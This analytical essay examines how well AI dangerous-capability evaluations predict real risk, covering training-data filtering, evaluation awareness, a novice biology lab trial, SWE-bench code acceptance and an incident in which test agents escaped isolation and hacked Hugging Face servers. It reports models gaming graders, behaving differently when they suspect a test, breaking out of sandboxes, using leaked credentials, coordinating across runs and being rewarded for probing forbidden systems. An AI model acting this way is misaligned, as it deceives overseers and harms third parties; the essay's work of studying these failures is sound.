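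Anthropic used a similar approach on another threshold that autumn. Help Net Security reports that, while training the model behind Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic limited its gains in skills that could speed up AI development, such as optimising the low-level code that runs on AI chips. Anthropic says the model is roughly as capable as Opus 5.5 in those areas and that its general programming ability was unaffected. This supports part of Mowshowitz's conjecture that the company had deliberately weakened the released model, though it doesn't establish that Anthropic did so to stay below a threshold. The claim that Anthropic limited one skill without affecting a closely related one also needs testing, because a user might get much of the restricted skill from the unrestricted one.

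### Whether such a gap survives fine-tuning

All five of Anthropic's cyber evaluations tested Opus 5 without further training, so they don't measure how much of its gap with Mythos 5 a little training would close. Anthropic could measure this with the equal-practice method of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, fine-tuning both models on the same cyber tasks and then comparing them on fresh ones. The gap on the Firefox test is 36 points. If it shrank to 9 after equal training, three-quarters of it would have come from lack of practice, and someone who stole the weights could close that part with similar training.

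Cyber training hardly improved gpt-oss, but it could help Opus 5 much more, because Opus 5 has the general skills for carrying out long tasks that gpt-oss lacked. The gpt-oss result therefore may not be a good guide to whether the gap would survive such training. Nobody has published an experiment that tests this.

The evidence on missing knowledge is better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The strict filter removed every document flagged by a list of terms, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. A weaker filter, used in the later stage, kept flagged documents that a small classifier judged harmless.

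A model could score 46 per cent on the original multiple-choice questions by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25 per cent for blind guessing. So the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also tried a format in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. These models showed no loss of general knowledge.

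O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over as many as 10,000 steps. The filtered models substantially resisted this, whereas earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, typically fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

Equally low scores can deserve very different amounts of trust, depending on whether dangerous knowledge was filtered out or suppressed. Circuit breaking, a suppression method, trains a finished model so that its internal processing of dangerous material becomes scrambled. It is related to unlearning, the attempt to remove knowledge from a model after it has learned it. Circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering on the initial tests, but it failed rapidly when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. The same fine-tuning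 left the filtered models' scores unchanged. A company that adapted a suppressed model to its own documents could therefore bring the dangerous knowledge back without meaning to.

Filtering was easy to get around, because even the filtered models made good use of a passage containing the answer when the researchers supplied one. Circuit breaking blocked this, and combining it with filtering gave better protection against several attacks. But no defence worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

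O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for the passage could read it without a model, so the model may add little. That is fair for simple facts, but a threshold for helping novices also covers explaining a passage to someone who wouldn't otherwise understand it, which a multiple-choice test doesn't measure.

Their attack also used little compute. Each run took about 17 hours on two processors, a tiny fraction of the budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed, and its 300 million tokens were less than a thousandth of the 550 billion used to train the models. The results show that filtering makes the knowledge harder to recover, but not that it would stop a well-funded group. The models were also far smaller than frontier models.

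Partial filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI cut several of gpt-oss's biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues expected the model to do worse in biology than o4-mini, which had no such cut and was about equal on general tests. After they removed the refusals from both models, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini in biology. This was not a controlled experiment, because the models differ in other ways, but the result is plausible, since a model can still learn a fact from five hundred documents after another five hundred containing it are removed.

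Training models on false information didn't work well either. O'Brien and colleagues mixed documents with deliberately wrong biology into the training data, and often found that the filtered models' scores rose. They suspect that the documents sounded enough like real biology to help the models guess correctly on the test.

### When leaving something out reduces the risk

Whether an omission reduces risk depends on who might misuse the model and what they can do to it. A customer who uses a closed model through a website usually can't retrain it. If the model can't build an exploit even when given manuals and worked examples, the omission protects against that customer, even if fine-tuning would quickly restore the skill. The same low score is much less reassuring if the threat is a government that steals the weights and can fine-tune them. For an open-weight model, the test has to combine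 fine-tuning with access to documents, because anyone who downloads the model can use both.

If a developer removes training material close to the test but leaves the underlying ability in place, the score falls more than the risk does. Suppose a developer stops training a model on hacking competitions while making it much better at programming. Its score on competition puzzles may lag, but an attacker trying to break into real software would still benefit from its programming ability. A low score on a different kind of cyber test, in which the model had plenty of time and help, would be better evidence that the risk had fallen. For Opus 5, that evidence is mixed, given AISI's results.

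Mowshowitz expects that keeping a model to Opus's size and leaving out cyber training "won't work for long", but he grants that it lets defenders use a better tool in the meantime. An omission protects less as models improve generally, so a developer that relies on one should repeat the fine-tuned test with every new model, even if it leaves out the same things each time.

### Models that recognise a test

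Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell, and tendency to say, that it is being tested. It became a practical problem for evaluators in 2025. In October, Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests and told researchers it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening. Later that month, Willison (2025) quoted Anthropic's explanation for withholding the full results of one set of tests, which used staged scenarios to give Claude Haiku 4.5 an opportunity for blackmail and other crimes. The model had often said it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in a real situation.

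By July 2026, Claude models could identify tests with high accuracy. AISI gave them pairs of records, one from real use and one a synthetic reproduction, and asked them to tell the two apart, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 72% |
| Mythos Preview | 84% |
| Opus 4.8 | 86% |
| Mythos 5 | 88% |
| Opus 5 | 95% |

Yet in AISI's main evaluation, Opus 5 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in only 9.8 per cent of cases. AISI attributes the low figure to its more realistic test environments. Recognising a test when asked is different from bringing it up unprompted, so counting how often a model mentions its suspicions gives a poor estimate of how well it can recognise tests.

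A model can also treat a task as a test without saying so. In one exercise, Opus 5 audited expenses under instructions that didn't mention grading. It was about to count one receipt twice, and its visible reasoning included a plan to note the overlap. Anthropic used an interpretability tool that translates a model's internal activity into short phrases, and one of these was "the grader likely won't care". The final report counted the receipt twice and didn't include the note. Such translations are only approximate, and Anthropic made these on an earlier snapshot of the model. But AISI also thinks there is evidence that models can act on unspoken awareness of being tested to some extent.

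Suspicion increased again with the models of late 2026. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a measurement from the Mythos 5.2 system card based on the model's internal activity. A judge looked for signs that the model both treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. It found them in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audit, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

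cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. This is the right complaint. If a model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, a figure of 43 per cent is harmless. If suspicion makes it behave much better, the audit could be badly misleading at 10 per cent.

A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is in a benchmark can make it cheat much less. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, which it took in 34 per cent of runs. When the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days, used one environment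 for the comparison and calls the results very tentative. On another task, which had real flaws in its scoring, Fable 5.2 still cheated.

If the finding holds up, we need to interpret low rates of misbehaviour in tests more cautiously than before. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 broke out of a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment, in 3.1 per cent of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. Better training may explain most of that improvement, but we can't say how much of it would carry over to real use without knowing how often the newer model recognised the scenarios and what it did when it didn't.

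### Why capability tests suffer less

All of these effects concern behaviour tests, which measure what a model chooses to do, whereas capability tests measure what it can do when it tries. A model that suspects it is in a behaviour test may choose differently, but recognising a hacking puzzle as a puzzle doesn't make it worse at hacking. Evaluators usually present capability tasks openly anyway.

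Awareness of being tested might make a capability score more accurate. METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol failed because the model cheated so much. If a line about benchmarks discourages cheating, as it seemed to with Fable 5.2, it could help an evaluator measure how much work a model can do without cheating, even though it spoils a test of honesty.

The two kinds of test overlap somewhat. A suspicious model may refuse a dangerous question it would otherwise have answered, which lowers its capability score. Testing a version without refusals removes most of that problem. A model could also recognise a capability test and deliberately underperform, but Anthropic saw no sign that this had affected its results when it reviewed 850 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests of Opus 5.

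That review did find a different reason for lower scores. In 16 of the transcripts, from cyber and AI research tests, the model found a way to get more points from the grader but decided against it because it would have been gaming the test. Those points would not have measured its ability to do the research, so an evaluator would be right to leave them out. On the cyber tests, though, noticing a weakness in a grader may be a relevant skill, so an evaluator who reads only the final score could underestimate the model.

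## Fourth check: whether scores agree with results outside the test

Even if a model earns its score on fresh questions with thorough elicitation, the score may still be a poor predictor of what happens when people use the model. Checking this requires comparing the score with a result outside the test.

The comparison needs an outcome that the developer can't train on directly, such as whether beginners finish a laboratory procedure or whether a software project accepts a piece of code. It also needs a prediction of that outcome based on the score, written down before anyone collects data. Without one, almost any result seems to fit the score. For example, if beginners fail with a high-scoring model, its developer can claim that they used it badly.

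A prediction can fail for reasons other than training against the test. If training inflated the score, the model should also score lower on an audit test. If the model does well on the audit test but is still little help in practice, the original test probably never measured the outcome, and new questions in the same style won't fix that.

### Virology questions and laboratory work

Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. It has 279 questions about virology laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. Virologists developed and reviewed the questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material. Even specialists find the questions hard. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the AI model Beam, gives experts' accuracy as 21.1 per cent on the 107 questions that don't need images. The report treats a VCT score as a measure of knowledge relevant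 to risk, not of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a lab in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked, which is close to the baseline of 2021 tools in OpenAI's threshold. The researchers chose the models partly for their VCT scores and used them without safety classifiers.

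Participants worked alone, with goals but no instructions, on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether they completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type common in gene therapy. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

A VCT score doesn't include a predicted completion rate. The closest things to a stated prediction are the rates the researchers assumed when planning the trial and a separate survey of subject experts and people with strong forecasting records.

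| Completed the core tasks | Internet only | With AI models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Forecasters' prediction | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.8 |

At the forecasters' rate, about 21 people in the AI group would have finished. Only 4 did, and chance can't plausibly explain the gap. The trial gives weaker evidence against their predicted ratio between the groups, because so few people finished in either group that the 95 per cent interval for the true ratio runs from about a quarter to 2.6. If AI access had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with so few completions would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it.

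After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also tended to get further. A larger share of it completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Some benefit is likely, but it was much less than people expected from models that outperformed experts on written tests.

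The participants' experience suggests why. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video shows how to handle cells and equipment. VCT's questions come from experts and use technical terms, but a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Most of the test's questions include an image, yet 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded one. These differences between the test and the outcome would remain even if no developer had ever trained on virology questions.

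DNA assembly is the one task where inflated scores might have contributed. The researchers had also picked the models for their results on cloning benchmarks, but in the trial the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Poor prompting by novices could also explain these errors. To separate the two explanations, experts could give the same models new cloning problems.

### What the trial can't show about newer models

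The trial mostly used models from the first half of 2025. GPT-5 became available to participants only in August, and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final week. Newer models may make fewer mistakes when designing DNA, and people may have become better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The real danger could also be smaller in one respect, because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

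The trial also doesn't show how much more a model with a higher VCT score would help participants. They switched freely between models of similar strength, so we can't compare a model that scores 40 per cent with one that scores 60. A developer who extrapolates from this trial to a 2026 model has to assume how much the difference in score matters. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, and a useful one would have to be much larger. Researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent.

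Developers have instead run exercises with experts. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes in thezvi, Anthropic describes expert teams working with Claude Mythos 5.2 on two scenarios, about viruses that infect bacteria and about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In each scenario, 13 or 14 of the 16 participants believed they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its second biology threshold.

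These exercises are closer to real research than a list of questions is, but they produce written reports, and nobody has carried out the work the reports describe. They also had no comparison group working without the model, so the only evidence of how much it helped is graders' estimates and participants' opinions. Such opinions can be unreliable. During Hong and colleagues' eight-week trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it was helping.

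OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports similarly mixed results from SecureBio, which concluded that GPT-5.6 could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience, but had important weaknesses in judgment. Knowledge scores are plausibly a better guide to how much a model helps experts than to how much it helps novices, since experts know what to ask and can reject bad advice. So far, the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the scores are a poor guide for novices.

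### Passing the tests and getting the code accepted

In software, researchers can observe an outcome outside the test much more easily. SWE-bench Verified uses hidden tests to judge a change, but in an open-source project a maintainer decides whether to accept it, and also considers whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the two standards. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects to review 296 changes by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the automated tests. The changes covered 95 of the 500 tasks. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted, without being told which changes came from people and which from AI models.

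The maintainers approved only 68 per cent of the human changes, so some of their rejections reflect differences of taste or changed standards. METR therefore expresses every result as a share of the human rate. Suppose a model passes the automated tests on 70 of 100 tasks and maintainers would accept 31 of its changes. Its adjusted acceptance rate is 31/68, or about 46 per cent, which is 24 points below its test score. METR found an average gap of 24 points, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed.

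An earlier METR comparison covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff did the reviewing. It also used much harder changes, which averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 for the human changes in the new study. The new study is better evidence about SWE-bench Verified, but we can't tell from it whether the gap is wider on large pieces of work.

Leaked solutions can't easily explain the gap. A model that had memorised the original fix would submit code close to what the project had already accepted, so leaks should raise both the test pass rate and the acceptance rate. Many rejections were for code quality, which the hidden tests don't check.

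Other rejected changes had passed the tests without properly solving the problem, and these became more common between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even as the pass rate rose sharply. We would expect this if training had rewarded passing tests by any means, though a model that attempts harder tasks could also produce more partial fixes. But from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, many tasks moved from failing the automated tests to failing only on code quality, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet then mostly improved the code quality.

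METR found that the gap varied between models, so subtracting 24 points from every score would not reliably correct a threshold based on the benchmark. GPT-5 did substantially worse on code quality than the Anthropic models, so equal scores from two developers don't necessarily mean equally useful code. Acceptance by maintainers also seemed to improve more slowly than the benchmark score, by 9.6 points a year, but METR considers this weak evidence because the difference shrinks when the comparison includes only models that led the field at release.

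METR doesn't interpret the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would normally revise a change after a first review. Better instructions might also fix many of the problems. If a threshold concerns a model's full ability, subtracting 24 points could be too generous to the model's developer. The subtraction is better suited to estimating how much work the model already saves. In early 2025, METR had found that open-source developers worked more slowly with AI, at a time when the best models solved 40 to 52 per cent of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own.

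The newest model in the maintainer study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Among models of that generation, those with higher scores produced acceptable code more often, but the scores greatly overstated how much of their work was ready to use.

### Simulated networks and the attack on Hugging Face

In cybersecurity, evaluators can make the test closely resemble the outcome, as AISI does with its simulated networks, or cyber ranges. According to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card, GPT-5.6 Sol completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Neither model completed a second range, Doing Life, which has antivirus software on every machine, but Sol reached step 21 of 23 in three attempts.

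AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security if it already had access and someone told it to attack. This is close to the stated prediction this check requires. AISI cautioned that its test ranges were smaller and simpler than real company networks.

OpenAI rated Sol as High in cybersecurity but below Critical. A model can reach Critical by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal, or by developing working exploits for unknown flaws in many such systems without human help. To rule out a Critical rating, OpenAI ran Sol for days at a time against browsers and other widely used software. Sol found promising flaws but never turned one into a complete exploit. When it announced Sol, OpenAI warned that "benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way a model may be used".

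The system card is dated 9 July 2026. Two days later, AI agents in OpenAI's tests began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure the hacking ability of Sol and an unreleased research model. It had switched off safeguards that would have hidden what the models could do, as good elicitation requires, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in a service that supplied software packages. They found login credentials exposed on the internet and used them to look for ExploitGym solutions on Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one compromised server to administrator-level control across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. OpenAI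 didn't connect the attack to its own models until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

AISI's results had correctly indicated that a model could move through a company's network. But those results were for a model that started with access and was ordered to attack, whereas these agents found their own way in and chose the target themselves. The attack doesn't contradict AISI's finding, which was worded as "at least", but it does show that the range results shouldn't be read as an upper limit. The comparison is also inexact because AISI's published results cover Sol, which did not do most of the attacking.

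### Whether the assigned level gave warning

Sol's own part in the attack fits its High rating fairly well. It reproduced an exploit that another agent had used, ran code on one server and copied some private data, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to get much further.

The research model drove most of the attack. It was about the same size as Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI does not appear to have published a capability level for it beforehand, so there was apparently no public rating that could have warned anyone. In its first disclosure, *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*, OpenAI described the model as "even more capable" than Sol and promised a review under the Preparedness Framework after the investigation.

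Experts in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) thought that the model met the definition of Critical. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's question about this. Its later technical report partly supports the experts, since it describes agents that found new flaws and attacked "hardened production environments" without human direction. But the agents relied partly on leaked credentials, and a successful attack on one company doesn't show that the model could break into many well-defended systems.

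It is also unclear whether the rating should apply to one agent or to a group. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents in separate test runs left each other messages on the package service and built on each other's discoveries. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack requires five discoveries and each agent has a 10 per cent chance of making each one. A lone agent makes all five about once in 100,000 attempts. With 30 agents working separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.03 per cent. If they share everything, the group needs to make each discovery only once, and the chance of getting all five rises to about 80 per cent.

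The 10 per cent figure is plausible. The security company Irregular tested Sol before its release and found that Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges in finding and exploiting unknown flaws in current products. A developer could reasonably take such a rate as evidence against autonomous attacks by a single agent, but it offers little reassurance about a large group of agents that share their results.

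Even an accurate High rating for the research model might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a High model only before deployment, while a Critical model needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI had no plan to release this model, and the attack happened during testing.

The agents' earlier conduct gave a better warning than their scores did. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports weeks of earlier signs, and OpenAI's own timeline supports this. Agents had reached the internet without permission by 26 May, and on 26 June they used an unknown flaw to gain administrator rights over the package service. A security alert the next day led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. METR had also found in June that Sol cheated too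 often for its time horizon to be measured. Someone could have recognised these warnings without a new test by comparing what the agents were doing with what the rating implied.

ExploitGym scores would have been of little use for this. OpenAI reports that the attack did not improve the agents' scores. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. An unsolved task counts as a failure, even if the agent broke into another company's servers while attempting it.

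Training contributed to the attack, according to OpenAI. It found that during one training run behind the research model, agents increasingly probed systems they were supposed to leave alone, and sometimes earned rewards for it. This is OpenAI's own account, and the independent analysis by METR and Redwood Research covers only events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). If OpenAI is right, training changed what the model tended to do when it got stuck, which is different from inflating or lowering its score.

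The mismatch therefore seems to arise mainly because the tests never measured the outcome. AISI's ranges and OpenAI's exploit searches measured what a model could do on an assigned task, while the attack depended on what many agents would do together when nobody had told them to attack. High range scores have been a reasonable guide to performance on assigned tasks, but outsiders could learn very little about the danger in OpenAI's own test environment from its finding that Sol fell short of Critical. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 18 August 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework.

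## Fifth check: whether the cutoff has moved or stopped separating models

An honest score on a sound test is of little use if the developer has moved the cutoff since its last report, or if the cutoff is unchanged but every new model passes, because the test then no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones. A reader can't see either problem in the score alone and has to compare two versions of the framework.

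Four things are worth comparing: the wording of the threshold, any numerical cutoff, who decides, and whether the change came before or after a model got close to the line. The best next step is to apply both versions to the same models. Suppose a developer used to require safeguards at 50 per cent on one set of research tasks, and now requires them at 50 per cent on a harder set:

| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | Old rule | New rule |
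|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's | 38% | 12% | Below | Below |
| This spring's | 56% | 24% | Over | Below |
| This autumn's | 81% | 52% | Over | Over |

Only the spring model changes category, so the developer has to explain why 56 per cent on the old tasks didn't indicate the capability. If no model had changed category, the revision would have had no practical effect yet. Outsiders can make this comparison only if the developer keeps running the old test for a while after replacing it.

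### When every model passes

On the Rasch curve from earlier, with a test of difficulty 0, raising a model's ability from 0 to 1 lifts its score from 50 to 73 per cent. An equal step from 3 to 4 lifts it only from 95 to 98 per cent. With 200 questions, the margin of error on the second difference is about 3.5 points, so the test is saturated, meaning it can't distinguish a model of ability 3 from one of ability 4.

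Models that pass the rule-out tests are in the middle ground described earlier. The developer can write a harder test, treat the model as though it had crossed the threshold, or rely on judgment.

A harder test may also soon stop separating models. In comments quoted in thezvi, METR said Claude Mythos 5.2 solved a clear majority of an internal set of research tasks representing about a month of unpublished academic work. The model also nearly saturated a long task of which earlier models had solved between half and three-quarters. ExploitBench, a browser-hacking test, still clearly separated Opus 5 from Mythos 5 in July, but Mowshowitz considered it essentially saturated by November. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

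### From pass marks to a staff survey

Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows what happens when a developer runs out of useful tests. The company's first policy, in 2023, used a pass rate on a group of practical tasks as a warning sign of model autonomy. In 2024 it turned to research and asked whether a model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's job, using programming and research tasks to rule this out. A fixed pass rate lets outsiders see how close a model is to the threshold, though it may be a crude measure.

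By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had done so well on the automated tests that they could no longer rule out that it had reached the threshold. Anthropic relied heavily on a survey of staff who used the model, and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. The survey had a small sample and coarse answer options, and METR thought its framing should change. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. In addition, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

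Suppose a company asks 20 randomly chosen employees whether the model could do a junior researcher's job, and all 20 say no. The share of all staff who would say yes could still be as high as 14 per cent, because at that share the chance of getting 20 noes is about 5 per cent (0.86 to the power of 20). If one of the 20 hadn't answered but would have said yes, the upper limit would be 22 per cent. A larger sample would narrow this range, but it would still measure only what staff believe about the model.

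METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked a substantial speed-up in research before full automation. It agreed with the conclusion only because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the fact that no one had publicly reported the model automating a key field. With the report alone, it would probably have disagreed. METR's updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, came to the same conclusion about the evidence. Anthropic was probably right about the model, but the survey gave outsiders little reason to think so.

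The Indian Express reports that, in later informal polls and interviews, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5.

Such a number is a poor measure of how fast the company's research is moving. Suppose staff work takes up 55 per cent of a research project's length and waiting for training runs takes up the rest. If staff work becomes 12 times faster, the project shrinks to 0.55/12 + 0.45 = 0.50 of its old length, so research runs twice as fast. If staff work is really only 6 times faster, research still runs 1.85 times as fast. The assumed share of staff work matters at least as much. With staff work 12 times faster, research runs 1.85 times as fast if that share is 50 per cent and 2.2 times as fast if it is 60 per cent.

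### A line at twice the earlier pace

Anthropic changed its threshold for automating AI research between its February and August reports. The August *Risk Report* (2026) lists this update among the changes to the policy, along with an updated threshold for developing novel biological and chemical weapons.

| What to compare | As applied to Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Version 3.4, from 8 July 2026 |
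|---|---|---|
| Wording | A model can fully automate entry-level research work | A model can replace all research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, with automation a plausible cause |
| Numerical cutoff | Tests that no longer ruled the ability out | Twice the earlier pace; no fixed test score |
| Who decides | Anthropic; METR reviewed the case afterwards | Anthropic; METR reviewed the case afterwards, and Anthropic could redact what it published |
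| How close the models were | Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule the threshold out | METR thinks models may have crossed it by 15 July |

The new wording is looser in one respect, because a model that could replace every junior researcher but no senior one would have crossed the old line but would not meet the first part of the new one. It could still meet the second part if it sped up research enough. The second part also covers the gap METR pointed out in May, because progress can double while people still do much of the work. Anthropic has not published the facts needed to tell whether any particular model would have crossed the old line but meets neither part of the new one.

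*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the policy's conditions for the doubling. Anthropic compares the current pace of progress with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest extended progress it has observed without such help. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. It must also seem likely that continuing the trend would bring still greater acceleration. The policy distinguishes this doubling in the pace of progress from a doubling of researchers' productivity.

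The choice of baseline could decide whether progress counts as having doubled. Suppose a capability index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, which is 1.9 times as fast. If the index rose by 12 points a year during the fastest extended stretch without AI help, progress is now only about 1.6 times as fast as it was then. In its August report, Anthropic was fairly confident that its speed-up in 2025 came from causes other than AI. If that faster stretch belongs in the baseline, a doubling is harder to reach.

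Anthropic tracks the pace of capability gains with AECI, its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks into one score using item response theory, which includes the Rasch curve. Acceleration is the index's recent slope divided by its earlier slope, and someone has to choose where "recent" begins. *Section 2*, an online summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives ratios from 1.86 to 4.3 depending on that choice.

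With a range like that, the starting date can matter more than the models. Anthropic first explained the result as a one-time jump, which was reasonable when the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, returned to the earlier trend. In July, Anthropic found that Opus 5 did not cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. By November, a change of slope fitted the data better than a single jump, according to the Mythos 5.2 system card as quoted by thezvi.

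The August report came between these two readings. *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (Benzinga, 2026) reports that Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low" with less confidence than before, because its best task-based tests had saturated.

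### From 26 October to 10 November 2026

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, so it had to describe its risks in a prospectus. Zinner compares three versions. In the first, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. The amended text also said that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold.

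METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR had read both the public and private versions of the August report and found that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

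Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes how Anthropic's public and private reports differed. The public report put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of 2. The private report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the company's overall speed-up might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". I think METR is right. Although the public wording was literally true, readers could not have known from it that Anthropic's estimate was so close to 2.

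METR's other document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers the later period and draws on about 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions, including that AI probably caused most of the current acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

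On 9 November, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. Its system card says Anthropic doesn't think the model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Mowshowitz reports that the card's central estimate of the pace is 1.88 times the earlier rate, and that 32 of 100 refits of the data gave 2 times or more.

| Estimate | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's calculation from the private August report, one leading indicator | 1.97 | None given |
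| METR: growth of the index since October 2025, unreleased models included | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% interval) |
| METR: overall judgment for October 2026 | About 2 | 1.3 to 3 would not surprise it |
| Mythos 5.2 system card, as reported by Mowshowitz | 1.88 | 1.62 to 2.28 (95% interval) |

These estimates rest on overlapping data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent studies. Every range in the table includes 2, so no one's measurements are precise enough for a cutoff at exactly 2, and small choices of method can put the same company above or below it.

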